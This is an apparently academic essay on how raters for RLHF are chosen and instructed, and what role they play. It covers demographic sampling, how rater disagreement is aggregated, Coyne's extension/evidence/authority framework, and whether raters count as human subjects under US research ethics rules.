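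The polling company YouGov asked 3,000 adults in each of the five countries to choose among four answers to everyday prompts. Zhang and colleagues found wide variation within each country but little difference between countries, and report that the models' English answers matched only 41% of people's preferences.

That figure probably makes the models look less popular than they are. One of the four options was Llama's ordinary answer, which Americans chose 61% of the time. The main analysis left out every case where someone chose it, because it often expressed the same values as one of the other three.

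With these choices left out, each American's position on the two scales rests on only five or six choices on average. People who picked at random would be scattered around the middle too, so some of the variation may come from people with no real preference.

### How much the choice of raters changes a model

The PRISM researchers simulated small groups choosing one chatbot for everyone. They drew groups at random, let each group pick its favourite of the 21 models, and measured how well the choice suited other people. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that people liked less on average. In the US, groups of 100 men made worse choices for the whole population than mixed groups of 100.

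Groups of 100 white people, however, seemed to make better choices for the whole US population than representative groups did, while leaving non-white people worse off. The higher average hid that loss, much as in the example of the 100 raters. No model satisfied most people, either. When US participants saw the most popular model beside three others, it was their first choice only 45% of the time.

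Ali and colleagues asked participants to rate answers to gender-related prompts for qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness, then trained seven open models on ratings from one group at a time. Models trained on women's ratings were about 3 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and the gap between models trained on white and Black participants' ratings was similar.

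How the researchers handled disagreement had a larger effect. Compared with the untrained models, toxicity fell by 0.242 when they kept every rating, 0.229 when they averaged the ratings for each answer, 0.158 when they took the majority's verdict, and 0.039 when they kept only the answers on which everyone agreed. Switching from majority voting to keeping every rating changed toxicity by 0.084, more than twice the 0.035 change from switching from men's ratings to women's.

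Keeping only unanimous answers may have worked poorly just for lack of data, since participants disagreed about 85% of the answers and this method would have discarded them all. Comparing averaging with majority voting is fairer, because both leave one rating per answer. That comparison suggests that majority voting discards useful information about how strongly people feel. It is weaker evidence that the better methods protect minorities, because averaging also blends a minority's view into everyone else's. The researchers counted lower toxicity as success, which does not necessarily mean the chatbot reflects more people's views.

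These experiments also used direct preference optimisation instead of reinforcement learning. When Ali and colleagues tried a reinforcement learning method, toxicity fell only about an eighth as much. Changing the raters could therefore have quite different effects in standard RLHF.

### What demographic groups reveal about individual views

Matching a sample on age, gender and ethnicity is useful only if these traits are related to people's views. Chasalow and Levy repeat a textbook example in which a researcher estimates the average length of people's right arms by choosing people with average left arms, which works because the two lengths are closely related. Age and gender are much poorer guides to what someone thinks about telling a dying woman the truth.

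Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested how well demographic traits predict a person's judgments. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 people had rated texts for qualities such as politeness, offensiveness and safety, and trained a language model to predict each person's ratings. Giving the model the person's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions slightly. Giving it an identification number for each person, which let it learn from that person's other ratings, improved them much more.

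The four traits gave almost no improvement for people the model had not seen before. The earlier gain came mostly from people whose combination of traits was unusual enough for the model to identify them individually. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight other datasets in which such traits, along with income and politics, also explained only a limited part of the differences between raters.

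Other studies find clearer links between raters' traits and their labels. In *P1SCO* (2026), gender, age, nationality, political ideology and personality all helped predict how people labelled social media exchanges, and people from the same group agreed with one another more than the whole sample did. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) reports that combinations of traits explain much more than single traits do.

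These findings can be reconciled. Suppose people choose between answers A and B, and 55% of women and 45% of men pick B. In a study of 1,000 women and 1,000 men, a gap that large would almost certainly not be due to chance. But guessing each person's choice from their gender would be right only 55% of the time, barely better than tossing a coin. Even so, a developer who asked only men would find that most prefer A, the opposite of what asking only women would show.

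A balanced sample is therefore worth having, even though demographic traits are weak predictors of an individual's views. It protects against a lopsided result but doesn't guarantee that the views that matter are included. Two women of the same age and education may disagree completely about the dying mother. In the ratings that Ali and colleagues collected, women agreed with other women about toxicity only modestly (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38), and the figure for men was the same.

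Developers can instead recruit people for their connection to the subject. *That is Unacceptable* (2025), a study of online comments about celebrities in public controversies, recruited 30 students, 17 activists and 10 academic researchers who were interested in the topic. The study did not require the group to be demographically balanced, and it let participants decline to label a comment. A developer could similarly ask bereaved families and hospice staff about the dying mother. But someone would have to decide whose connection counts, and people who volunteer may have stronger views than most.

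### Experts and elected representatives

Some judgements need expertise. If a user asks about a dose of morphine, even a perfectly representative sample of the population could easily prefer the wrong answer. People can also want things that are bad for them. Kirk and colleagues mention participants who wanted chatbots to seem human, despite evidence that this can cause harm.

Ali and colleagues argue that expert knowledge should support democratic participation, not replace it. This aim is reasonable, but asking raters to compare responses makes it hard to separate questions for experts from questions on which everyone should have a say. A rater choosing between responses A and B has to judge both how patients react to a prognosis, where a palliative care doctor's knowledge helps, and what a daughter owes her mother, where it helps much less.

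*Experimental Publics*, a study of public events for testing AI systems, connects this problem to a 1920s debate between the American writers Walter Lippmann and John Dewey. Lippmann doubted that ordinary citizens could judge complex public questions, while Dewey thought they could learn to do so through discussion, which raters who work alone do not have.

Another objection is that nobody elected the raters. In *Democratic Perspectives and Institutional Capture of Crowdsourced Evaluations*, sarin and Bao criticise companies and researchers for describing crowdsourced ratings as a way to "democratize" AI. Most such projects only ask people to rate or rank a model's answers. The raters do not choose the questions and cannot make the company act on the results. Kirk and colleagues accept a similar point about PRISM, calling participation in it "thin" because people who give feedback do not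 usually share in the profits.

This is a strong objection to calling ratings democratic, but a weaker one to collecting them. Governments can learn from opinion polls even though nobody elects the respondents, as long as someone accountable makes the decision. Community Alignment's instructions told raters to consider only their own opinions, so they could hardly claim to speak for others. Whether raters should have any authority of their own depends on their intended role.

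### Who counts as "the public"

Widening the sample also raises the question of which population it should represent. Dai (2026) considers three possibilities in *Who is the public?*, written after a workshop on public feedback at the University of California, Berkeley.

The public could mean a product's users. Their conversations show how people use AI in real life, and Dai has studied posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT for this reason. But such records rarely show why someone asked a question or what happened afterwards. They also leave out people who are affected by a chatbot without using it, such as the dying mother in the example, whose daughter is the user.

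Alternatively, researchers can recruit people for a study or a poll. They can then ask about motives and choose a balanced sample, but the setting is less natural. Dai also notes that academic studies typically pay up to $10 an hour, less than the minimum wage in 30 US states, and that the workshop's participants were unsure how this pay affects who takes part. She thinks polls can still give a rough picture of opinion, for example that AI experts are generally positive about AI while the US public is generally negative.

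The last possibility is to let anyone report a problem. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose a system in which users of a particular AI product can report experiences they found problematic, and an organisation combines the reports over time. People who complain are not a representative sample of the population, so the reports could not show how common a problem is. But they could reveal problems that nobody had thought to ask about. For example, a daughter could report that a chatbot's blunt advice had led to a terrible conversation, which a rater comparing two responses could not have known.

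### What a better sample leaves out

Such a report would explain what went wrong, whereas a comparison only records which answer someone picked. Community Alignment partly fills this gap, because raters explained their choices in 44% of the comparisons. One preferred a reply "for its measured advice and recognizing each child develops at their own pace". This explanation is more informative than the choice alone, but it mostly describes the reply. The rater does not say why they care about children developing at their own pace, or whether they have children.

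The researchers got these explanations by asking for them, not by recruiting a broader group. In the example of the 100 raters, 18 of the 20 people from the religious minority picked B, some to let the mother decide and others to shield her from the news. If the developer recruited 10,000 raters, it would learn more precisely how many people pick B, but not how many do so for each reason.

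## Whether a rater is a member of the research team, a representative or a research subject

The role a developer wants raters to play also affects what it can conclude from their choices between answers. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters can apply the developer's own standard (extension), tell it something it did not know (evidence) or make the decision (authority). Coyne argues that developers rarely say which role they have in mind. A rater can also be a research subject, a person about whom a study gathers and analyses information, and in the US that status can bring legal protections.

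### Extension, evidence and authority

Under extension, raters stand in for designers who lack the time to judge every case. A rater who reads the two answers to the user with the dying mother should pick the one she thinks the designers would pick. If the designers disagree, they can overrule her.

If a rater's choice is treated as evidence, it gives the designers a reason to change their minds. She may know something they don't, such as how patients tend to react to a blunt prognosis, or she may help them find out what a community thinks.

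If a rater has authority, her choice counts because of who she is, whether or not she is likely to be right. Coyne compares such raters to a "mini-legislature". A single rater doesn't have this authority, but Coyne suggests that a group could acquire it if its members are a random or representative selection of the public and the company agrees to be bound by their decisions.

| Role | Whom to recruit | What to tell them | How to treat disagreement |
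|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Choose what best fits company policy | As error, which the designers can correct |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Judge by what you know | As a sign that someone is wrong |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative group, or people who know the community well | Say what the community would think | As part of the result, so keep the proportions |
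| Authority | A random, representative group | Decide what the system should be allowed to do | As a dispute to settle fairly, perhaps by majority vote |

Disagreement among raters needs different treatment in each case. Suppose 11 nurses judge whether an answer gives a safe dose of morphine, and each is independently right 70% of the time. The majority will be right about 92% of the time, so a developer improves its data by keeping only the majority's verdict. But if the developer wants to know whether a community finds an answer offensive, and 30% of people do, then that 30% is the finding, and a majority vote would discard it.

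Coyne classifies InstructGPT as a case of extension, because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and chose raters who agreed with them. Anthropic's early assistant is closer to evidence, since the company let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. Coyne's main example of authority is jury learning, a 2022 method in which a developer chooses which groups of people, in what proportions, should determine a model's verdict. This is not a strong example, because the developer picks the jury instead of selecting it at random from the public, and nothing in the method binds the developer to the jury's verdict.

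Coyne considers authority and extension incompatible. A company that hires raters for agreeing with its researchers, and drops those who stop agreeing, cannot claim that the raters decided anything independently. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because a rater cannot follow two standards where they differ. They don't conflict when the designer's own standard is to find out what is true or what a community thinks. Evidence and authority can be compatible. For example, people accept a jury's verdict partly because the jurors were chosen at random and partly because juries tend to get the facts right.

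When developers mix roles carelessly, parts of the procedure can work against each other. For example, a developer might recruit families who keep bad news from the sick, because they know of harms that others overlook, and then remove them for disagreeing with its researchers. Coyne finds milder cases in both early systems. OpenAI wanted raters who judged as its researchers did, but also asked candidates for which groups they could recognise offensive speech. Anthropic wanted its workers to judge independently, but discussed hard cases with them in a chat channel. The criticism of OpenAI seems too harsh, because designers who want to know what offends a particular group have good reason to hire people who can tell, and this looks like the exception that Coyne allows.

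Vague instructions also cause a problem Coyne calls fragmentation. One of OpenAI's raters might take the request for "helpful, truthful, and harmless" answers as an order to apply company policy, another as a request for her own view, and another as a question about what most people think. The reward model then trains on a mixture of all three.

A company can also describe its raters' role misleadingly. It might announce that a representative sample of the public had decided how its chatbot talks about death, when its own staff had screened the raters and overruled awkward answers. If the chatbot then gave a family terrible advice, the company would seem to share the blame with the public for a decision it had made alone. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering". Under extension, which treats raters as part of the research team, the company is clearly responsible.

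To avoid these problems, Coyne recommends splitting a judgement into parts and collecting each part separately. In the dying mother's case, palliative care staff could supply evidence about how patients react to a prognosis. The company could set the chatbot's tone, since Coyne thinks that a developer has a right to decide how its product speaks and that nobody else has a strong claim to be consulted about style. Reasonable people persistently disagree about what a daughter owes her mother. If no independent standard settles that question, Coyne would rule out evidence and leave a choice between extension and authority.

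This advice depends on knowing what kind of question one is asking, and people disagree about that too. Someone who believes that patients have a right to hear their prognosis will say that the question has a correct answer, and that a vote can't settle it any more than it can settle the right dose of morphine. Coyne accepts that the choice of role is "effectively a metaethical question", or a question about the nature of moral standards. The proposal also leaves open how much each part should count in the final score. Coyne suggests that developers could decide this using extension, evidence or authority too, but someone must first choose among those three, and at present the developer does.

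The same distinctions apply to AI feedback. A company that writes principles for a model to apply is extending its own judgement, while the model provides something like evidence about how people use words such as "cruel", drawn from its training text. In a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, a group of outsiders, chosen for example because it is representative, picks the principles, so the model extends that group's judgement instead of the company's.

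### Instructions that set a standard or ask for an opinion

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, make a related distinction between prescriptive and descriptive instructions. Prescriptive instructions tell raters to apply one standard, whatever they think of it, while descriptive instructions ask for their own opinions. A social media company that wants a model to enforce its content policy needs the first kind, and a researcher studying what people find hateful needs the second. Röttger and colleagues argue that the creators of most datasets for language research had chosen neither. The resulting data don't show the range of people's beliefs or the consistent application of any one belief.

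To illustrate the difference, they randomly divided 60 people into three groups and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Group of 20 | Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
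| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Same as the prescriptive group | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The percentages make the descriptive group look more united than it was. Its kappa implies that chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement, because people put most posts in the same category.

The control group is the most informative of the three. Its members read the prescriptive question and a definition of hate speech, yet they agreed with each other no more than people asked only for their opinion, and the posts that divided them did not differ systematically from those that divided the opinion group. They seem to have answered with their own views instead. This supports Coyne's concern about vague instructions, but it suggests that raters given only a brief definition of "harmless" may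 mostly report their own opinions rather than mix roles.

For the prescriptive group, someone had to decide which belief about hate speech to write down. Writing it down lets outsiders read and dispute it. But detailed standards can be very long. The guidelines for Facebook's moderators, which a whistleblower shared in 2021, ran to 300 pages. Raters also still have to use their own judgement where the guidelines have gaps.

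Descriptive instructions have a different drawback, because a researcher needs dozens or even hundreds of raters to capture the spread of opinion about a single item. One study that Röttger and colleagues cite collected labels from 641 people, but for only 15 texts. OpenAI usually had one rater per comparison, far too few for this purpose. Anthropic's instructions were closer to the descriptive kind, so it had little reason to treat its workers' disagreement with its researchers as poor work.

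Prescriptive instructions suit raters who act as an extension of the research team, and descriptive ones suit raters whose answers are evidence about a community's views. Neither kind quite fits the other roles. A nurse who checks a dose of morphine should give the correct answer, not the company's opinion or her own feelings. A rater with authority has to decide what a chatbot should do for everyone, which may differ from what she would want for herself. She might want answer B if her own mother were dying and still think that a chatbot should be free to give answer A.

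### Information about a rater or from a rater

US regulations on research with people, known as the Common Rule, developed in response to abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. In that study, from 1932 to 1972, researchers observed 399 Black men with the disease and left them untreated even after an effective treatment became available. Under the rule, most research with human subjects needs approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that checks whether a study is ethical. Many other countries have modelled their regulations on it.

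Whether the US Common Rule covers a rater depends on how it defines research and human subjects. Research is a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A human subject is "a living individual about whom" a researcher obtains information by interacting with the person, or by intervening in their life or surroundings, and then uses, studies or analyses that information. A person is also a human subject if the researcher obtains or uses private information that identifies them. Interaction includes ordinary communication, so giving someone a task through a website counts as interaction.

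Academic projects that hire raters usually involve research, interaction and the use of information, so the difficult question is whether that information is about the raters. In *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, Kaushik, Lipton and London (2023) propose asking whether the information that researchers analyse is about the worker or merely comes from the worker. A patient's blood pressure is information about the patient, even if the researcher only wants to learn about a disease. When a worker marks the verbs in a sentence, the information comes from the worker but is about the sentence.

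In some studies, crowdworkers are clearly human subjects. In one of Kaushik and colleagues' examples, researchers paid people to write questions about a passage and offered a second group a bonus for questions that fooled an AI model, then compared how the two groups worked. In another, each person wrote seven truths and seven plausible lies, and the researchers studied how deception varied with age and gender.

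Kaushik and colleagues argue that people who only label data belong to the research team. Researchers sometimes label data themselves and sometimes pay crowdworkers to do it. They reason that if both do the same task, both should be classified the same way, either as team members or as human subjects. Researchers who label their own data are building a tool for the research, much as a laboratory technician prepares equipment, and do not seem to be experimenting on themselves. Workers who do the same job should therefore count as team members too.

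They add that it would be absurd to count everyone who supplies information for a study as a human subject, even when the information is not about them. Every scientist who gave a colleague a measurement would then be a human subject, and biologists and psychologists would need ethics approval to talk to their own teams.

Some review boards nevertheless come close to this broad reading. Kaushik and colleagues quote guidance from Loyola University under which a project counts as human subjects research if the researchers interact with participants, such as through a survey, and will publish the data. Whittier College takes a narrower view and gives interviewing students about cafeteria menus as an example of something that may not count.

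In *Beyond Fair Pay*, Shmueli, Fell and colleagues (2021) doubt that labelling is so clearly separate from being studied. Workers may reveal their own mood when they classify emotions, or their politics when they identify hate speech. Amazon's Mechanical Turk also gives researchers each worker's completion time, which is information about the worker even if the task is to mark verbs. Shmueli and colleagues cite University of Washington guidance that questions about what people think of something are usually about those people.

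Comparing answers A and B resembles answering the question about cafeteria menus, since the rater is judging a product. But she is also saying what she thinks, so whether a university considers her a research subject could depend on which guidance its board follows.

The symmetry argument is convincing if the rater's job is to apply written guidelines, because a researcher could do the same job and the study would only take longer. It is much less convincing if the developer wants the rater's own view. A researcher who wants to know what bereaved people think about telling a dying mother the truth can't answer for them, even though the screen and the buttons would be identical. The answers are useful partly because of who gives them, so the researcher and the rater would not be doing the same task. The absurd result does not follow either, because a board could treat opinions as information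 about people when researchers analyse them as opinions, without extending this to every remark one scientist makes to another.

We can use Coyne's roles to help apply the test. A rater who judges on the designers' behalf or checks a fact supplies information about the chatbot's answer, while one who supplies evidence of a community's views gives information about herself, which the researcher generalises to people like her. Ordinary RLHF is hard to classify because developers often ask raters what they prefer but use the choices only to train a reward model. Kaushik and colleagues would probably treat this as labelling, because they classify most work on training data that way.

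Raters with the authority to decide how a chatbot should behave fit the test for research subjects least well. An election is not research on voters, even though votes express their opinions, because its purpose is to make a decision and not to produce generalisable knowledge. The same reasoning would apply to these raters, unless someone later studied how they had voted.

### When researchers reuse the choices to study the raters

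Suppose a university laboratory collects 10,000 comparisons from raters, trains a reward model on them, and publishes the data with the raters' names replaced by numbers. A year later, a second laboratory downloads the data and studies whether individual raters consistently favour gentleness over candour.

Under Kaushik and colleagues' reading, ethics review may not be necessary for either laboratory. The first interacted with the raters but did not analyse information about them, while the second analysed information about them but never interacted with them and had no data that identified them. A single laboratory that did all of this in one study would have needed review, although the raters' experience would have been the same.

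Kaushik and colleagues call this a loophole and illustrate it with published work. Several teams released collections of questions or sentences written by crowdworkers, with anonymous worker numbers attached. In 2019 another team used these collections to show that a model trained on some workers' writing did worse on other workers' writing. The team also trained models to identify which worker had written a text.

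OpenAI did something similar when it tested how well its reward models predicted the choices of new raters. By Kaushik and colleagues' reasoning, this analysis was at least partly about the raters. A university team that had collected and analysed the data in the same study would probably have needed to consult its board.

Reuse also matters when the original task was unpleasant. Kaushik and colleagues mention a project that asked crowdworkers to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Its researchers also sorted offensive language into types, so someone could infer from the data which workers tended to use which type. Removing names protects the workers from some later harms, but it does not show whether anyone checked that they were treated well in the original task.

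The main remedy Kaushik and colleagues propose is to add the word "releases" to the rule, which now covers researchers who obtain information about people by interacting with them and then use, study or analyse it. A laboratory that planned to publish data from which others could learn about its workers would then need review before collecting the data. Later teams could use the anonymous data without review as long as they did not try to identify anyone.

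This would not stop a single team from dividing its work into two projects and keeping the data to itself. To address that, Kaushik and colleagues suggest that boards assess related studies together. Researchers would have to describe in advance what they might later want to ask, which is difficult in machine learning because questions often arise only after the data exist. Kaushik and colleagues also want the Office for Human Research Protections, the federal office responsible for the rule, to explain what "about" means.

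The added word would bring their position closer in practice to the broad reading they reject. Almost any public set of comparisons with rater numbers could help someone study the raters' values, so many academic teams that published preference data would then need review. That seems reasonable, since only the teams that collect the data can explain possible later uses to the raters beforehand.

Under the current rule, later teams can properly say that they had no contact with anyone. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026), which reanalyses existing ratings, gives this as the reason it needed no ethics approval.

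### Two studies with expert raters

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 practising lawyers to assess AI-written legal documents. The lawyers scored each document against a rubric for some tasks and compared documents in pairs, as raters do in RLHF, for others. The researchers had instructed a model to write at three levels of quality, so they could check which method better recovered the intended order. The lawyers preferred the document from the higher level in 66.9% of comparisons, while rubric scores put the higher level first 54.2% of the time, with ties counted as half.

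The researchers' review board classified the project as exempt human-subjects research, a category for low-risk studies that don't need full review. The lawyers were still human subjects, and they received consent materials explaining the study's purpose, the time it would take, the pay, the risks and what would happen to their data.

This classification fits Kaushik and colleagues' test, because the study was largely about how lawyers judge. The researchers recorded how many years each lawyer had practised and how long each judgement took. They also regenerated the lower-quality documents to make them longer than the better ones, then had 12 of the lawyers repeat 300 comparisons. The lawyers' preference for the better document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. This does not prove that they were biased towards length, since longer legal documents may contain more useful analysis. The result still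 concerns the lawyers as well as the documents, and it could not have come from a dataset of their original choices, because the better document was also longer in 99.3% of those pairs.

The same choices are now public, so a developer could train a reward model on them. The lawyers would then have supplied information about the documents for one purpose and about themselves for another.

By contrast, the raters in *TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026) were co-authors of the paper, which states that the study "did not involve external human subjects". The system trains therapy chatbots on simulated patients, and a language model scores each conversation. To check the scores, the two raters, both licensed therapists, rated 116 simulated conversations on 11 skills, such as setting an agenda and understanding the patient, and flagged four kinds of unsafe behaviour.

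The conclusion seems right, but the reason implied by the word "external" is weak. By the symmetry argument, it shouldn't matter that the therapists were authors. Two hired therapists who gave the same ratings would also have been part of the team, because the ratings were about the quality of the conversations.

The researchers did analyse how often the therapists agreed. Agreement was fairly high for pacing (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72) and low for guided discovery, the skill of helping patients reach their own insights (0.23). The team left two of the 11 skills out of the chatbot's reward because agreement on them was too low. This was a check on the measuring tool, and if such a check were enough to turn raters into human subjects, nearly every project that reported agreement would need review. *JudgmentBench* went further, since one of its main questions was how experts judge.

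### How often researchers report ethics review

Researchers who use crowdworkers have seldom mentioned ethics review in their papers. Shmueli and colleagues examined 6,776 papers from three leading conferences on language technology between 2015 and 2020, and found 703 that used crowdworkers. Only 14 of these (2%) mentioned review by an ethics board or an exemption from it, while 122 mentioned pay. Some of the others may have obtained approval without reporting it. Many may not have needed it, since some tasks, such as marking parts of speech, would not make workers human subjects under Kaushik and colleagues' test.

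Boards also treat similar work differently. *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (2021) reports that New York University's board considered building crowdsourced language datasets exempt from its oversight, even when researchers experimented with data collection methods. Kaushik and colleagues consider such experiments clear cases of human subjects research. These views may be compatible if the board meant that the experiments were human subjects research of an exempt kind. But if it meant that the workers were not human subjects at all, they disagree about one of the easiest cases.

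NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, now asks authors in its checklist about risks to participants and ethics approval. Papers from 2026 give quite different reasons for their answers. *MemArena* (2026), which tests AI memory assistants, had three unpaid raters check answers about simulated data. The team sought no review because it collected no personal data from the raters and saw little risk. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) calls its annotation "innocuous" and concludes that it needed no approval. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) answers "No" because the draft did not record whether anyone had reviewed its annotation study.

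Three papers are too few to show how common these answers are, but they do show that researchers still confuse whether a study is exempt with whether its raters are human subjects. Low risk can make a study exempt, but it does not determine whether the raters are human subjects. Kaushik and colleagues also stress that a researcher cannot declare a study exempt without the board. Calling a study "innocuous" may still lead to the right conclusion if the raters only supplied information about the AI's answers.

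### What each status brings

| Status | What a rater can gain | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the research team | Credit, and influence over the study | Hired raters seldom receive either |
| Paid worker | Pay, and any workplace protection that the law or the contract provides | Nobody independent has to review the task |
| Representative | A share in the decision | The company must agree to be bound |
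| Research subject | Ethics review, informed consent and the freedom to stop | Much company research is outside the rule |

A rater can be both a paid worker and a research subject, as most of the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* were. The data company Snorkel AI recruited 40 of the lawyers and typically paid them between $100 and $150 an hour. The other 11 took part through their law firms' voluntary programmes and received no extra pay.

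Calling crowdworkers members of the team does not give them what team members usually have. The therapists in *TherapyGym* are named as authors, could influence the method, and knew what the ratings were for. A contractor who compares two model outputs normally has none of these. Kaushik and colleagues argue about how to classify the activity, and they accept that people doing the same work may have different entitlements under their agreements.

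For people who are not research subjects, Kaushik and colleagues would rely on employment law, workplace safety rules and other labour protections. This division makes sense in principle, because an ethics board is poorly placed to settle a wage dispute. But many raters are contractors, as OpenAI's were, and the US federal minimum wage covers employees, not independent contractors. The NeurIPS code of ethics says that workers who collect or label data should earn at least the minimum wage in the data collector's country, but the code binds only researchers who submit papers to the conference.

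Research subjects have different protections. Where the rule's full consent requirements apply, researchers must explain the study and tell people that they may stop at any time without penalty. A rater could then leave a distressing task without losing benefits she was already entitled to, though leaving would not undo any training on choices she had already made. Exempt studies, which probably include much of the research with raters, face lighter requirements.

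The rule also applies to private companies only in limited cases. It covers federally funded research and institutions that have agreed to follow it, and almost all US universities apply it to their studies regardless of who pays. A company that funds its own research and has made no such commitment can collect millions of comparisons without review. The lack of federal funding explains this better than the rule's definition of research, which Shmueli and colleagues say excludes research in industry. OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT offered general findings about how to train models, so it would probably have met the definition. Closing the loophole would therefore change practice in universities more than in the companies that train the most widely used chatbots.

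Labour disputes show why raters need employment protections. The data company Appen dismissed some of its AI raters and later reinstated them. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, called this part of a wider pattern of "very swift retaliation" against technology workers who organise. Her comments predate 2025 and are a critic's interpretation of the dispute. Ethics review would have done little to help the raters, because their complaint was about their employer, not a study.

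More recent guidance tries to combine the two kinds of protection. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) advises researchers to warn raters about offensive material, obtain their consent, and tell them how their data will be used. It recommends basing pay on local wages, wages where the research takes place, and any risks in the work. It also suggests following ethics boards' practices where no board has jurisdiction. These recommendations are voluntary, but a company could adopt them without deciding whether its raters are human subjects. Before a rater compared the answers about the dying mother, the company would tell her whether it wanted her own opinion and whether anyone might later study her choices.

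## The argument that RLHF uses people's judgements without studying the people

A company could tell its raters how it will use their choices and still learn nothing about why they make them. Several critics think this is unavoidable with RLHF. None of them sets out the whole case, so the argument below is reconstructed from separate papers, and a critic who holds one step may not accept the others.

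1. What people value depends on their experience and their reasons, and makes little sense without them. Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues, in *Nothing Comes Without Its World* (2024), defend this idea under the name "situated values".
2. A comparison records neither the experience nor the reasons. The same paper makes this complaint about the tasks that developers give to raters.
3. Nobody can recover them from the choices alone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues and Edelman and colleagues support this step when they argue that a ranking cannot show why someone ranked things that way.
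4. Developers reward agreement between raters and accurate prediction of their choices, which removes evidence that could reveal the reasons. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, come closest to this when they write that RLHF filters out or collapses disagreement.
5. RLHF can therefore predict which answers people will approve of without showing what they value or why.

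The conclusion is about evidence, not about how well chatbots behave. It could be true of a chatbot whose answers everyone liked.

### Values in a situation

Arzberger and colleagues draw on feminist epistemology, a branch of philosophy that studies how gender and social position affect what people come to know. Their title quotes the theorist Donna Haraway, who held that all knowledge comes from someone in a particular position. Applying this to values, they say that people who share a value can still differ over what it means, how to live up to it and how it ranks against other values. For example, two families may both value honesty with the dying, but one may think this means volunteering the prognosis, and the other that it means answering truthfully if asked. Either family might rank comfort above honesty if the dying person became confused and frightened.

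A developer who knows only that a rater "values honesty" therefore knows little about which answer she would want the daughter to receive. The rater's lived experience, meaning what she knows from having been through something, could fill part of the gap. Suppose the rater's own father learned of his illness by overhearing two relatives. She may know how lonely secrecy can be for the patient, something a researcher writing a questionnaire might never think to ask about. Her account is good evidence that this harm exists and of what it was like, but not of how often it happens, and she may generalise too readily from her father's death.

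Some evidence for the first premise comes from people who noticed conflicts of value while using chatbots. For *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people who used chatbots for research to keep a diary of replies that didn't fit the situation. Two weeks later, the participants discussed their entries in small workshops of about three hours. One had asked how to handle distress among people taking part in a study, and the chatbot suggested that excluding people in the middle of a mental health crisis would go against the study's "lived experience approach". Another asked for publications about anti-slavery movements and received mostly American material.

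The researchers deliberately gave participants no list of values. Participants rarely stated their values openly in the diaries, but revealed them when explaining why a bad reply mattered. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), a study of AI systems that act on a user's files and accounts, argues that ready-made lists can obscure local values. It adds that the values people state in a design exercise don't show which ones they feel an agent respected or undermined once it has acted.

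The diary study was small, and the researchers recruited participants through their own academic networks. Many entries described plain errors, such as invented sources, and a few participants had nothing to complain about. Participants often struggled to connect their entries to values, even with help. The study shows that using a chatbot can bring out concerns a person might not have listed beforehand. It does not support Arzberger and colleagues' stronger suggestion that nobody may be able to define a value concretely before a relevant situation arises.

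That suggestion is also hard to reconcile with the work of psychologists such as Shalom Schwartz, who holds that people in all cultures share a fixed set of basic values. But the argument about RLHF doesn't depend on that suggestion. Even if everyone valued honesty and kindness in general, a developer would still need to know how a particular person applies them to a dying mother.

### What developers could add to a comparison

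To illustrate the second premise, Arzberger and colleagues imagine a crowdworker who asks a model for advice on stress. One reply offers practical strategies and the other offers sympathy. The worker is acutely stressed at the time and picks sympathy, but the data doesn't record how she feels. They say that RLHF would treat her choice as a preference for sympathy in all situations. That claim is too strong, because a reward model can take account of any information in the prompt. The problem arises when the prompt leaves out the circumstance that mattered, as in their example.

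Developers can collect more than choices, as Community Alignment did with written reasons and PRISM did with detailed profiles. The second premise is therefore true of the usual data format, but comparing two answers does not require that format. The larger obstacle is that an ordinary reward model trains only on the choices, so a developer must find another use for the reasons.

Asking for reasons might also improve the choices. Arzberger and colleagues cite research in which raters who had to explain their choices gave more reliable labels, perhaps because they had to reflect. But reflection can change a preference as well as clarify it. *Constructive Alignment* describes eliciting a preference as "itself an intervention", and reviews research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. A rater who has to justify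 picking the gentle answer B may form a view about dying mothers that she didn't hold before.

### Two raters who choose A

Suppose two raters, Ruth and Owen, both pick the frank answer A. Ruth wants the mother to control her last weeks and thinks the mother needs the facts to do so. Owen doesn't want her to have that control. He rejects answer B because it would let her set the pace, and he thinks the family should get the conversation over with and start making decisions. Their records are identical even though their reasons are nearly opposite.

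Another comparison could distinguish Ruth from Owen. Suppose two new answers, E and F, are equally frank, but E suggests asking the mother what she wants to do next, while F suggests that the family agree on a plan before speaking to her. Ruth would choose E and Owen would choose F. The third premise is therefore too strong if it means that no set of choices could reveal a reason.

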